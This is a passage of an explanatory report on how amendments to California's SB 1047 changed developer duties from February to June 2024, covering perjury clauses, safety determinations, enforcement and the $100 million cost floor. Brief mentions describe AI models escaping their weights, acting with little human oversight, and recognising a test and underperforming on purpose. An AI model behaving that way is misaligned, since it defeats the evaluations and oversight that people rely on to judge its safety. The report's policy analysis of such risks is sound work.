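# How amendments changed developer duties in California's SB 1047, February to August 2024

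## SB 1047 and how its text changed during 2024

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies training the largest artificial intelligence models. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The Legislature amended it ten times and passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

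The bill addressed very large-scale harm, which it called "critical harm". The enrolled text (the final wording sent to the Governor), reproduced in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. Finally, it covered other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill left privacy and misinformation to other bills, which some critics faulted.

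In California, a bill's "sponsor" is often an outside group. The California Legislative Counsel, in *A Guide for Accessing California Legislative Information on the Internet*, defines a sponsor as the legislator, private individual or group who developed the legislation and advocates its passage. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on catastrophic AI risk; Encode Justice, a youth-led AI policy group; and Economic Security California. Its opponents included Meta, the California Chamber of Commerce, and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress.

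Most of the bill's duties applied to the "developer" of a "covered model", an AI model large enough to come under the bill. Before training such a model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol, which was a plan for testing the model, guarding it and managing its risks. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. The bill also regulated operators of large computing clusters, protected whistleblowers and provided for planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

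### Compute, fine-tuning and open weights

Training a model means feeding it data and adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that help determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The bill measured the size of a training run by the arithmetic involved. One FLOP is one operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the main threshold was 10^26 of them. (Strictly, the term means a floating-point operation; the bill counted integer operations as well.)

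The 10^26 figure is a total number of operations, not a speed. The bill separately defined a computing cluster by its speed, requiring a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations. A real cluster with the same maximum would run below it and take longer.

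As of June 2024, the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the bill's compute threshold, according to the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The European Union had set a comparable threshold at 10^25. The staff also pointed out that any fixed threshold could prove wrong, since better data and designs might one day make a 10^25 model dangerous, and 10^26 models might turn out to be harmless. Compute serves as a proxy for capability because a developer can calculate it before the model exists.

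Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data, which changes its weights. It can take very little compute. The committee staff cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that put the original training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). According to OpenAI's own guidance, behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the staff estimated at about 200,000 tokens. By these figures, the original training used about 65 million times as many tokens. A bill that regulates developers therefore has to specify who is responsible for a model after someone else has fine-tuned it. SB 1047 did this by distinguishing a new covered model from a "covered model derivative", a copy or modified version that does not count as new.

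The question matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and fine-tune them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A company that keeps its weights private can withdraw access. Meta, the most prominent company releasing open weights in 2024, told the Los Angeles Times that Llama 3 had been downloaded 20 million times since April (*This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024). The committee staff stressed that the bill's shutdown requirement covered only models the developer controlled, so a downloaded copy would contain no remote "kill switch". Other duties did extend to derivatives outside the developer's control.

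### Perjury, penalties, injunctions and negligence

Perjury is the crime of declaring something important to be true, under oath or in a document signed under penalty of perjury, while knowing it is false. In California it is a felony with a sentence of two to four years. An honest mistake is not perjury, even if it is careless. The threat matters to a company's officers because it falls on the individual who signs.

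The June text let the Attorney General, the state's chief legal officer, seek civil penalties and injunctions. A civil penalty is a sum that a defendant pays to the state for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. The penalty could be up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later violations. An injunction (or "injunctive relief") is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. The Attorney General could ask a court to order the deletion of the model and its weights, which could cost a company with a valuable model far more than the penalty. The court could issue such an order before any catastrophe if it found an imminent threat to public safety.

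Negligence is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. What counts as reasonable depends mainly on how likely the harm is, how severe it would be and how burdensome the precautions are. In an ordinary negligence suit, the injured person must also prove that the failure caused the injury, so courts usually apply the standard after harm has occurred. A statute can instead require reasonable care directly, so that a developer can breach the duty before anyone is hurt.

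"Reasonable care" became SB 1047's legal standard only in August 2024, though Senator Scott Wiener's office had used the phrase when it announced the bill. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* said that developers must "take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing serious harm". The bill's February text set a different test.

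### How the Legislature amends a bill

A California bill goes through committees in the house where it starts, then to a vote of the full house, and then repeats these steps in the other house. SB 1047 started in the Senate, and its wording could change at almost any point in the process.

Before a committee hears a bill, the bill's author can submit author's amendments. These need the committee chair's signature, according to the California State Assembly's *Glossary*, and the house can then adopt them without a hearing or a committee recommendation. Wiener amended SB 1047 this way four times. Committee members adopt committee amendments by a roll-call vote at the hearing, and the full house approves them at the bill's second reading, usually without debate. Five of the ten amended texts came from committees. The tenth set of changes came on the Assembly floor at third reading, when a bill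 is ready for debate and a final vote.

These labels show how an amendment entered the bill, not who originated it. A committee may impose changes on an unwilling author or adopt a package that the author has already negotiated with critics. The August amendments formally came from the Assembly Appropriations Committee, but Wiener announced them and said they took account of concerns raised by the AI company Anthropic.

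The Appropriations committees, which review bills that cost the state money, can also place a bill on the "suspense file", setting it aside for a later hearing. Both houses' committees did this to SB 1047, the first on 6 May and the second on 7 August, and each later released it with amendments.

The Legislature reprints the whole bill after every amendment. Under its *Joint Rules* (2023), published by LegiScan, each print shows new words in italics and deleted words struck through, but only for changes since the previous print. The markings in the 22 August print cover three days of changes and do not show that an earlier version exposed developers to perjury charges. Tracing a duty from February to August therefore requires comparing the full texts.

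The Senate first passed SB 1047 in May, before the Assembly added the cost floor and made the August amendments. Because the Assembly had changed the bill, the Senate had to vote on whether to concur, that is, to accept the changes. It concurred on 29 August, in its only floor vote on the terms that reached the Governor.

### The twelve texts

Under the earliest texts, developers could avoid most duties by making a "positive safety determination". Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* described this as a reasonable belief that a model neither had a "hazardous capability" nor came close to one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. A hazardous capability was the ability to enable mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks causing $500 million of damage, or comparable harm. From April until June, the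 bill called this release from duties a "limited duty exemption".

The dates, routes and votes below follow the action history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

| Text (2024) | Committee or vote behind it | Main change to developers' duties |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill in the Senate | Sets the first duties, with release by positive safety determination |
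| 20 March | Author's amendments, before the Senate Judiciary hearing | Opens the spring revisions, which widen the use of perjury and lower the safety standard |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary, 9–0 on 2 April | First of three April revisions, during which the release becomes the limited duty exemption |
| 16 April | Author's amendments, before Senate Governmental Organization (which passes the bill 11–0 on 23 April) | Second April revision |
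| 30 April | Author's amendments, before Senate Appropriations | Third April revision, with the exemption in place |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations, 5–0 on 16 May | Keeps the exemption; the Senate passes this text 32–1 on 21 May |
| 5 June | Author's amendments, before Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | Limits covered models to those costing more than $100 million to train |
| 20 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection, 8–0 on 18 June | Removes the exemption and adds outside audits from 2028 |
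| 3 July | Assembly Judiciary, 9–1 on 2 July | Revises enforcement; the exemption does not return |
| 19 August | Assembly Appropriations, 11–3 on 15 August | Ends certification under perjury, adopts reasonable care, narrows the Attorney General's suits and adds a $10 million fine-tuning threshold |
| 22 August | Assembly floor, at third reading | Final adjustments; the main changes of 19 August stay |
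| 3 September (enrolled) | Assembly, 48–16 on 28 August; Senate concurrence, 30–9 on 29 August | None; a clean print of the text that both houses passed |

Opposition to the bill in the legislature grew during 2024. No senator voted against it in committee, and one did on the floor in May. In August, sixteen Assembly members voted against it on the floor, and nine senators voted against concurring in the Assembly's amendments.

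On 15 August 2024, the Assembly Appropriations Committee voted to release the bill from the suspense file with changes, and Wiener announced what they would be. News coverage often calls these the "August 15 amendments", but the amended text did not appear in print until 19 August. Reactions between those dates were based on the announcement, not the statutory wording. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the changes seemed "more about optics than substance". Anthropic, which had asked for amendments in a letter of 23 July, would say only that it planned to review the new language once it was available. This was the safer position because the bill's effect depended on phrases such as "reasonable care".

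### An illustrative developer

To see the practical effect of each change, suppose a company trains a model from scratch with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, using compute worth $200 million at market prices.

This illustrative developer is above the compute threshold by half. The February text, as a legal note on JD Supra described it, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", and had no cost test. From 5 June a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train. The developer makes that assessment itself, reasonably, using the average market price of cloud compute when training starts. What the company actually pays is irrelevant, so it gains nothing by owning its chips or negotiating a discount, and salaries do not count toward the figure. At $200 million the company clears the cost floor too, and its model is a covered model in all twelve texts. (From 2027 the later texts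 would have let a state body reset the compute threshold, though not the $100 million floor, which the enrolled text adjusted only for inflation.)

A training run can meet the computing-power test without meeting the cost test. The company's figures imply a price of about $1.33 for every 10^18 FLOP, so a run of exactly 10^26 FLOP would be worth about $133 million. That fits the estimate by Wiener's office that training at the threshold would cost over $100 million. If market prices fell by half before training began, the company's own run would be worth $100 million, which does not exceed the floor. The model would then not be covered by any version of the bill from 5 June onward, although the earlier versions would still have covered it because the number of operations would be the same.

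## What the February 2024 bill required of developers

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (State of California, 2024), as Wiener introduced it on 7 February, based a developer's duties on whether the developer could make a positive safety determination before training a model. A developer that could do so certified the determination to the state and went ahead, while one that could not had to put safeguards in place, train the model under them and test the result. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had the largest input into these rules, according to Eric He's (2024) Politico analysis of the introduced text, *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark*.

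### Who counted as a developer

The bill defined a developer as any person that "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" an AI model. Because owning a model was enough, a company that trained a model and one that later bought it were both developers, and the bill did not divide the duties between them. The definition excluded end users, computing clusters, cloud and machine-learning platforms, and application developers who built on other people's models.

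The bill also covered models that did not pass 10^26 operations if they could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as models that did on common benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. A model that fell short on one benchmark still counted if its general capability was similar. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, written the week the bill appeared, that this would cover startups as they learned to match large models with less computing power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* that at most three existing models would plausibly qualify: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude. Both claims can be true, since Mowshowitz was counting the models covered in 2024 and Ball was describing what the definition might cover later.

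Most duties applied only to covered models that were not "derivative", the bill's first term for what it later called covered model derivatives. The term also included models combined with other software. It excluded only "entirely independently trained" models, and the bill set no limit on how much further training a derivative could receive. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the spring version, asked what would stop a company from training an existing model for ten times as long and calling the result derivative. The bill therefore required little of people who fine-tuned a covered model, while the model's original developer had to anticipate what they might do with it.

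### The determination before training

Before training began, the developer had to "determine whether it can make a positive safety determination". To make one, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. It had to allow for a reasonable margin of safety and for modifications after training, including further training, access to new tools or data, the removal of safeguards and integration with other software. A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

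One part of the definition favored developers by treating a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without access to a covered model. Help that a criminal could get just as easily from a search engine or a smaller model did not count.

A developer could also make a positive safety determination if its model would score lower, on all relevant benchmarks, than either a model not covered by the bill that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or any model that already had a positive safety determination.

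The developer then sent the Frontier Model Division, the new state office, a certification under penalty of perjury that gave the basis for its conclusion. The developer did not need the division's approval. In a later explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the campaign for the bill stressed this point and described the process as self-assessment.

After making a determination, the developer still had to re-evaluate its safeguards periodically, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, if it sold access to the model, publish a uniform price schedule. Safety incidents included theft or escape of the model's weights, a critical failure of the controls on a hazardous capability, and sustained unsafe behavior by the model that no user had requested.

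An unreasonable determination did not protect a developer either. A determination was unreasonable if it was inaccurate because the developer had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk or a weakness in its testing. A risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a body such as the US AI Safety Institute, had identified it by the time of release. A determination could therefore be reasonable when training started but become unreasonable months later because a competitor had identified a risk in the meantime.

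### Training without a determination

A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model, but first had to meet the conditions in section 22603(b). It had to protect the model and its weights from theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by skilled and well-funded attackers. It also had to be able to promptly shut down every copy and derivative on computers under its control.

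It also had to implement "all covered guidance". This included applicable guidance from the Frontier Model Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It also included standards from standard-setting organizations, industry best practices, and safety practices generally recognized by experts in academia or the nonprofit sector. Developers who sought a determination had to take account of the same material. Ball doubted that so many sources would always agree. Mowshowitz answered that only "applicable" standards counted and that the law would not treat contradictory advice as a ban.

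Legislative staff partly agreed with the critics. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version for the hearing on 2 April, called the language "arguably overly vague". It also reported that Wiener had left the term open on purpose, because nobody could yet specify all the appropriate guidelines.

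The most demanding requirement was a written safety and security protocol. It had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a developer who followed it would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or enable anyone else to produce a derivative with one. Alternatively, it could provide the same assurance that the developer's safeguards would be sufficient to prevent critical harm from such a capability, so the bill did allow developers to build models with hazardous capabilities.

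The protocol also had to specify in advance which tests and results would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability. It had to explain how the tests allowed for expert fine-tuning and later modification, in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. It had to state the conditions for a full shutdown and word its requirements so that outsiders could readily check whether the developer had followed them. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of the protocol, conduct audits, review the protocol every year, and give the Frontier Model Division a copy.

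Finally, the developer could not start training if there was still an "unreasonable risk" that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. This was the only listed condition that barred training because of the risk itself.

### Testing, release and the three certifications

Once training ended, the developer had to run the tests in its protocol and see whether it could now make a positive safety determination. If it could, it had to file a certification with its reasons, methods and results, and the remaining precautions no longer applied.

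If the developer could not, it could still release the model if it met further conditions. It needed reasonable safeguards to prevent people from using the model or its derivatives to cause critical harm. It had to place reasonable requirements on developers of derivatives. As far as reasonably possible, it had to ensure that investigators could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm, back to the model and the responsible user. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

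These conditions were hardest on developers of open-weight models, who cannot control what others do with the weights. Ball concluded that a model without a determination would be "impossible to open source". *Thoughts on SB 1047* reached much the same conclusion for models with hazardous capabilities, but considered this a reasonable trade-off because nobody can reverse an open release. The post also argued that developers could openly release models above 10^26 FLOP if their tests had cleared them, contrary to the common claim that the bill banned such releases. In practice, a company like Meta would have needed a determination before publishing a covered model's weights.

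A developer that never made a determination had to certify its compliance every year. The certification had to describe the hazardous capabilities that the model had or might have, the test results, and the risk that the protocol would be insufficient. It was one of three different certifications in the February text.

| Certification | When the developer filed it | Signature and oath |
|---|---|---|
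| Determination before training | On making the determination | Under penalty of perjury; no particular officer named |
| Determination after training | Within 90 days, and no more than 30 days after public or commercial use began | No mention of perjury or of a particular officer |
| Annual compliance, for models without a determination | Yearly, on a date set by the Frontier Model Division | Signed by the chief technology officer or a more senior officer; no mention of perjury |

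The words "under penalty of perjury" appeared only in the rule on determinations made before training. The Legislative Counsel's digest, the official summary at the front of the bill, could easily mislead readers about this because it mentioned "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury" directly after describing the annual certification and never mentioned the pre-training certification.

An honest mistake is not perjury, so Ball, who noted that he was not a lawyer, overstated the perjury clause when he read it as making a felon of anyone who "is wrong about their model's safety". An officer who had seen internal doubts and signed anyway would have faced a greater risk. Because the company had to be able to exclude a possibility, a prosecutor might have pointed to fairly modest doubts.

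### The illustrative developer's two routes

The example company's training run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would be about fifteen times as large as the largest run to date. Its chances of reaching a determination before training depend mostly on what other companies have already done.

Suppose a rival has trained a model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, tested it and made a positive safety determination. The illustrative company forecasts that its model will score lower on every relevant benchmark. It reviews the covered guidance, certifies the comparison under penalty of perjury and starts training. It needs no protocol under the bill and may publish the weights after training. If it forecasts a higher score on even one relevant benchmark, however, it cannot rely on the comparison. *Thoughts on SB 1047* suggested relaxing this rule because benchmark results are noisy and the bill did not list the benchmarks.

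Suppose that nobody has trained a model this large. The company expects its model to outperform every existing system, so it has no stronger model to compare it with. It secures its weights, builds a shutdown capability, writes its protocol and sends the state a copy. It then trains the model and brings in experts to try to draw out dangerous abilities. If they find none, even after fine-tuning, and the results leave an adequate margin, the company certifies this and is free of most duties. If they find that the model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, the company may release it only with adequate safeguards, and its chief technology officer or a more senior officer must sign a compliance report each year.

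### Could anyone exclude the possibility before training?

Critics focused on the determination that developers had to make before training. Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March that the bill required it "before the capabilities of a model are even truly knowable". The group called the determination "effectively impossible" and predicted that the rule on third-party modifications alone would halt the development of covered models. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) argued in April that the certainty needed to certify under penalty of perjury was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain".

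The technical side of this objection was strong. Developers can forecast a model's average performance from the computing power used to train it, but specific abilities are harder to predict, and developers cannot test for them before training. Ball pointed out that models often show "emergent" capabilities, which appear during training without anyone predicting them. Wiener conceded much of this to the Senate Judiciary Committee, saying that performance on individual tasks was less predictable than average performance and that "without testing it is impossible to rule out the chance" of hazardous capabilities in the next generation of models.

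Developers also had to account for later modifications, which made the task harder because the bill set no time limit on them. A company might have to consider tools and fine-tuning methods that nobody had yet invented. *Thoughts on SB 1047* proposed counting only modifications that used less than 25 percent additional computing power and relied on methods available within about two years.

The bill's test was whether an attack would be significantly more difficult without a covered model, so a model could contribute to an attack without being hazardous. Some objections relied on too strict a reading of this test. Ball had GPT-4 write a convincing phishing email (a message that tricks its reader into giving an attacker access) and asked how a developer could be sure that such an email would never help someone attack critical infrastructure. But if GPT-4 fell below the threshold for covered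 models, as Ball thought it might, its ability to write the email suggested that this particular help would not make a larger model hazardous.

The industry coalition led by CalChamber went further and described a "catch-22" in which a developer had to test a model to make the determination but could not train the model until it had made one. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff rejected this reading. The bill required a developer only to determine whether it could make the determination, and a developer that could not was free to train under safeguards. The staff expected that most developers would be unable to make it. Mowshowitz likewise called the determination an "escape clause", though he agreed that a developer probably could not know in advance whether a model worth training was safe.

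The bill's text supports the staff's reading. If the determination had been unattainable, developers could still have trained frontier models, but the leading companies would normally have had to take the full set of precautions.

The bill's supporters accepted that result. They expected the determination before training to help companies behind the frontier, which could use the benchmark comparison. *Thoughts on SB 1047* estimated that perhaps three organizations would have to build an argument from scratch, while others could cite a stronger model that someone had already cleared. Companies at the frontier would have to take precautions that Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee followed practices the leading developers had pioneered. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test models before release and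 protect their weights.

Mowshowitz warned that the comparison could mislead if a developer deliberately held down its model's scores or compared it with a model whose maker had inflated its results. A forecast could also be wrong, the benchmarks might not measure dangerous abilities, and a model might recognize a test and underperform. The February text thus set a very high standard for proving safety directly, but the comparison could clear a model on fairly weak evidence.

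### Enforcement under section 22606

The bill required the Attorney General to sue ("shall commence a civil action") if he had "reasonable cause to believe" that someone was violating it. The court could choose whether to grant a remedy ("may"), and the conditions varied by remedy.

Preventive relief meant injunctions, restraining orders and similar orders, including an order to delete the model and its weights. A court could grant it "only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety". A separate paragraph allowed the court to order damages for people who had been harmed, or a full shutdown of the model, without repeating this condition. On a literal reading, a court needed more evidence of danger to order a model's deletion than to order its shutdown.

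Civil penalties did not depend on harm or imminent risk either. The caps were the same as in the June text: 10 percent of non-labor development cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If the illustrative company's $200 million of computing power were its only non-labor cost, the limits would be $20 million and $60 million. If it wrote a sound protocol but failed to send the state a copy, nobody would be in danger, and a court could not order the model's deletion. The Attorney General would still have to sue once he had reasonable cause, and the court could impose a penalty of up to $20 million.

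CalChamber called these penalties excessively harsh. Mowshowitz thought the fines were relatively limited and worried that the bill's enforcement provisions were too weak. He considered injunctions and possible deletion the main remedy.

The bill also tried to stop companies from using subsidiaries to avoid liability. Defendants were jointly and severally liable, so the state could collect the whole penalty from any one of them. A court had to extend this liability to affiliated companies if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would hinder recovery.

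Private individuals could not sue under the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told Eric He that the bill's sponsors had discussed allowing such suits but settled on a narrower proposal they considered politically reasonable. Injured people kept any claims they had under other laws, and the Frontier Model Division was to propose model jury instructions for such cases.

When Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the bill, it said the Attorney General could hold a developer accountable for causing severe harm by "behaving irresponsibly", or for negligence that posed an imminent threat to public safety. This fairly described when a court could issue preventive orders, but it left out the penalties, which a developer could incur for breaking any of the bill's rules, even before its model had harmed or threatened anyone.

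## March to early June 2024: wider perjury, a lower safety standard and a cost floor

Wiener's amendments between March and early June 2024 lowered the safety standard for developers but exposed the people who signed for them to more criminal liability. On 16 April he extended the threat of perjury from one certification to all three. On 5 June he eased the test for exemption from the bill's main duties and added a cost floor that removed cheaper models from its scope. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May, with the wider perjury rules but before the June changes.

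### Protection for honest errors

By 20 March, the bill protected a developer that made a "good faith error" in determining that its model was safe. The developer had to report the error to the Frontier Model Division within 30 days of finishing training and stop operating the model until it had taken the precautions that applied to models without a determination. The developer would then count as having complied with the rules on determinations made before training.

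The clause helped a company that made its determination before training and learned from its first tests that it was wrong. It did not protect a company that discovered the error on the 31st day or after a user had exposed it. Since an honest mistake was never perjury, the clause mattered mainly for civil penalties.

In its analysis of the 20 March text, the Senate Judiciary Committee noted a conflict with another clause, under which an "unreasonable" determination did not relieve a developer of its duties. A developer could make an unreasonable determination in good faith by overlooking a foreseeable risk. On 16 April Wiener resolved the conflict in developers' favor by adding that an error reported in time did not make a determination unreasonable.

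The committee's amendments, in the State of California's print of 8 April, corrected a drafting error. The compute test had covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", which, read literally, excluded models trained in 2025. The committee explained that "in 2024" should have been removed in an earlier edit. The amendments did not change the main duties. A developer still had to consider whether it could make a positive safety determination, and the Attorney General still had to sue over suspected violations.

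### The determination becomes an optional exemption

Wiener's 16 April amendments to the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption". They also said that a developer "may", rather than "shall", determine before training began whether its model qualified.

Under the earlier wording, even a company that intended to take every precaution would have violated the bill if it had not worked through the question first. From 16 April, such a company could go straight to the precautions. The new wording also largely answered the industry coalition's "catch-22" argument that developers could not train a model until they had cleared it. The new name was also more accurate, because developers that obtained the release still had some duties, such as reporting safety incidents.

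The standard for the exemption did not change in April. A developer still had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one.

### Perjury reaches every certification

The 8 April text applied the penalty of perjury only to the certification of a determination made before training. On 16 April Wiener extended it to the certification that followed testing and to the annual certification of compliance.

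The idea may have come from the Senate Judiciary Committee. Two weeks earlier, its staff had suggested that Wiener might "harmonize the certification process" with the rules for determinations before training. The staff did not mention perjury in this suggestion, but the oath was one of the clearest differences between the certifications.

The 16 April amendment extended the bill's perjury penalty to developers that never claimed their models were safe. Each developer's chief technology officer, or a more senior officer, would have to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company had complied with all of section 22603, the core of the bill. That included securing the weights, following the safety protocol and reporting incidents on time.

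If the illustrative company's chief technology officer signed the annual certification knowing that a team had skipped one of the protocol's tests, the company would risk a civil penalty under the 8 April text. The 16 April text added the risk of a felony conviction for the officer. The oath mattered most for plain facts, such as whether a test took place, and least for the bill's many questions of reasonableness, on which an officer could be honest but wrong.

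The certification after testing later covered more developers. In the April text, a developer filed it after concluding that its model qualified for the exemption. By 5 June, the developer had to file it "upon determining if" the exemption applied, which on its face included developers whose models had failed the tests. The change first appeared in the text of 30 April or 16 May. Under the 5 June text, developers still had to make all three certifications under penalty of perjury.

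### More discretion for the Attorney General, and a delay in remedies

The February text required the Attorney General to sue on "reasonable cause to believe" that someone was violating the bill. The 16 April text provided that he "may" sue if he "finds" a violation. He could therefore overlook a late filing or a harmless technical breach, or let a cooperative company fix the problem. The bill set out no procedure for making a finding, so in practice developers gained mostly from his freedom not to sue.

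Wiener made several smaller changes on the same day, some easing developers' position and others tightening it.

| Provision | 8 April text | 16 April text | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance to follow | Included standard-setting bodies and practices recognized by academic or nonprofit experts | Only guidance from the Frontier Model Division and NIST, and industry best practices, where relevant to hazardous models | Eased |
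| Other precautions | No general duty | Any other "reasonably necessary" measures, before training and before release | Tightened |
| Test procedure | Had to allow for expert fine-tuning and later modifications | Also had to address use of the model to modify models or create new ones | Tightened |
| Reports of behavior no user requested | Sustained unsafe behavior | Any behavior that materially raised the risk of use of a hazardous capability | Mixed |
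| Employees' concerns | Protection for reports to the Attorney General | Also an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the employee | Tightened |
| Damages | Monetary damages for people harmed | Also punitive damages, which punish the defendant beyond compensating the victim | Tightened |
| Shared liability | Each defendant liable for the whole penalty | Only for affiliated companies structured to avoid liability | Eased |

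The shorter list of guidance gave developers less relief than it seemed to. Wiener had just removed guidance from standard-setting organizations from the list, but the new duty to take other reasonably necessary measures still required developers to consider it where applicable.

By 5 June the bill also limited what courts could do about early violations. For a violation before 1 January 2026, a court could not impose a civil penalty or order a developer to delete a model. It could order a full shutdown only if the model presented an imminent threat to public safety. For a violation before 1 July 2025, a court could not award damages to people harmed.

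The bill did not contain these limits on 16 April. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz's clause-by-clause review of the June amendments, does not list them, so they were most likely added on 30 April or 16 May. A California law signed in September 2024 would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2025, which would have given developers a full year without penalties. During that year, the Attorney General could still have sought other court orders in response to harm or an imminent threat.

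By 5 June the bill also specified which harms could justify a preventive order: death or bodily harm, harm to property and theft of property. The April text had referred only to "harm". An imminent risk to public safety remained a separate ground.

### "Reasonable assurance" replaces excluding the possibility

SB 1047 was amended on 5 June, two weeks after the Senate vote. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended that day, a developer qualified for the exemption if it could "provide reasonable assurance" that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The amendments also added a definition, under which reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

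The old wording required a developer to exclude the possibility that its model "may come close" to a dangerous ability. Now the developer needed only adequate grounds to believe that the model was safe, so some doubt could remain. It still had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for modifications made at any time after training.

Since February, "reasonable assurance" had been the bill's standard for the safety and security protocol. On 5 June Wiener extended it to the exemption and to the test results that could support it. He also eased the requirement for any safeguards a protocol relied on, which now had to prevent an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm rather than the harm itself, as earlier texts had required.

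A court could have read "exclude the possibility" as requiring near certainty. The June text ruled out that reading, so the change was more than a clarification for developers planning their compliance, although Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought it only clarified what the earlier words had meant. The new text did not say how much assurance was enough.

Another change on 5 June raised the baseline for judging whether a capability was hazardous. The test had been whether an attack would be significantly more difficult without access to any covered model. The amendment narrowed this to covered models that did not qualify for the exemption, so the help attackers could already get from exempt models became part of the baseline.

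Mowshowitz, who credited this point to Charles Foster, welcomed the change because comparing a model with a world without covered models could have become absurd as such models spread. The change also carried the risk that small steps could add up to a large increase in what attackers could do, because each newly exempt model would raise the baseline for the next.

### The illustrative developer seeks an exemption

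Suppose again that the illustrative company is about to train the most capable model yet, using 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The company has no stronger exempt model to compare it with. Its only evidence is clean test results from models about a fifteenth the size and a forecast of how much the new model will improve on average.

Under the May text, the company would have had to rule out a dangerous ability that nobody could yet test for. Under the June text, it could argue that its evidence gave reasonable assurance despite that uncertainty. That argument would still be weak, because a fifteenfold increase in computing power is large, specific abilities are hard to forecast, and the company must also allow for what others may later do with the model. A cautious company would still write a protocol and train under safeguards.

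The lower standard would help a developer more after training. Suppose outside experts spend weeks fine-tuning the model to draw out help with biological weapons and find little beyond what exempt models already provide, but one tester suspects that a better method might reveal more. An opponent could have cited this suspicion under the old standard as a possibility the developer had not ruled out, whereas under the new standard it would not by itself defeat the exemption, as long as the tests were sound and left a reasonable margin.

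The company would then certify its methods and results under penalty of perjury. The June standard made the certification safer to sign, because the signer no longer had to declare that the company had ruled out a possibility. But knowingly leaving out a test that had found a serious danger could still be a crime.

### The $100 million floor

On 5 June Wiener deleted the performance test, under which the bill had covered models that matched larger ones on benchmarks. He also added the $100 million cost floor, which would rise with inflation from 2026. The bill now covered only models that met both the compute test and the cost test.

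The performance test had drawn criticism since the spring. CalChamber's coalition said developers could not tell what the definition meant in practice. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff also found it unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Wiener promised to clarify it. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reported in *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* that some critics feared the bill would eventually cover smaller companies' models as training became more efficient.

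Supporters had been citing the $100 million figure for months. Encode Justice told the Senate Judiciary Committee that models of this scale would cost at least that much, and Wiener described them as "today costing in excess of $100 million". At that stage they were using the figure to estimate who the bill would affect. Once it became a legal condition, a fall in computing prices could take a model outside the bill's scope.

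Mowshowitz argued that this could happen very soon. He cited a rough estimate by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older type of AI chip. At the lower price, a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations would cost $105 million and barely exceed the cost floor. Clark expected the next generation of chips to cut costs much further.

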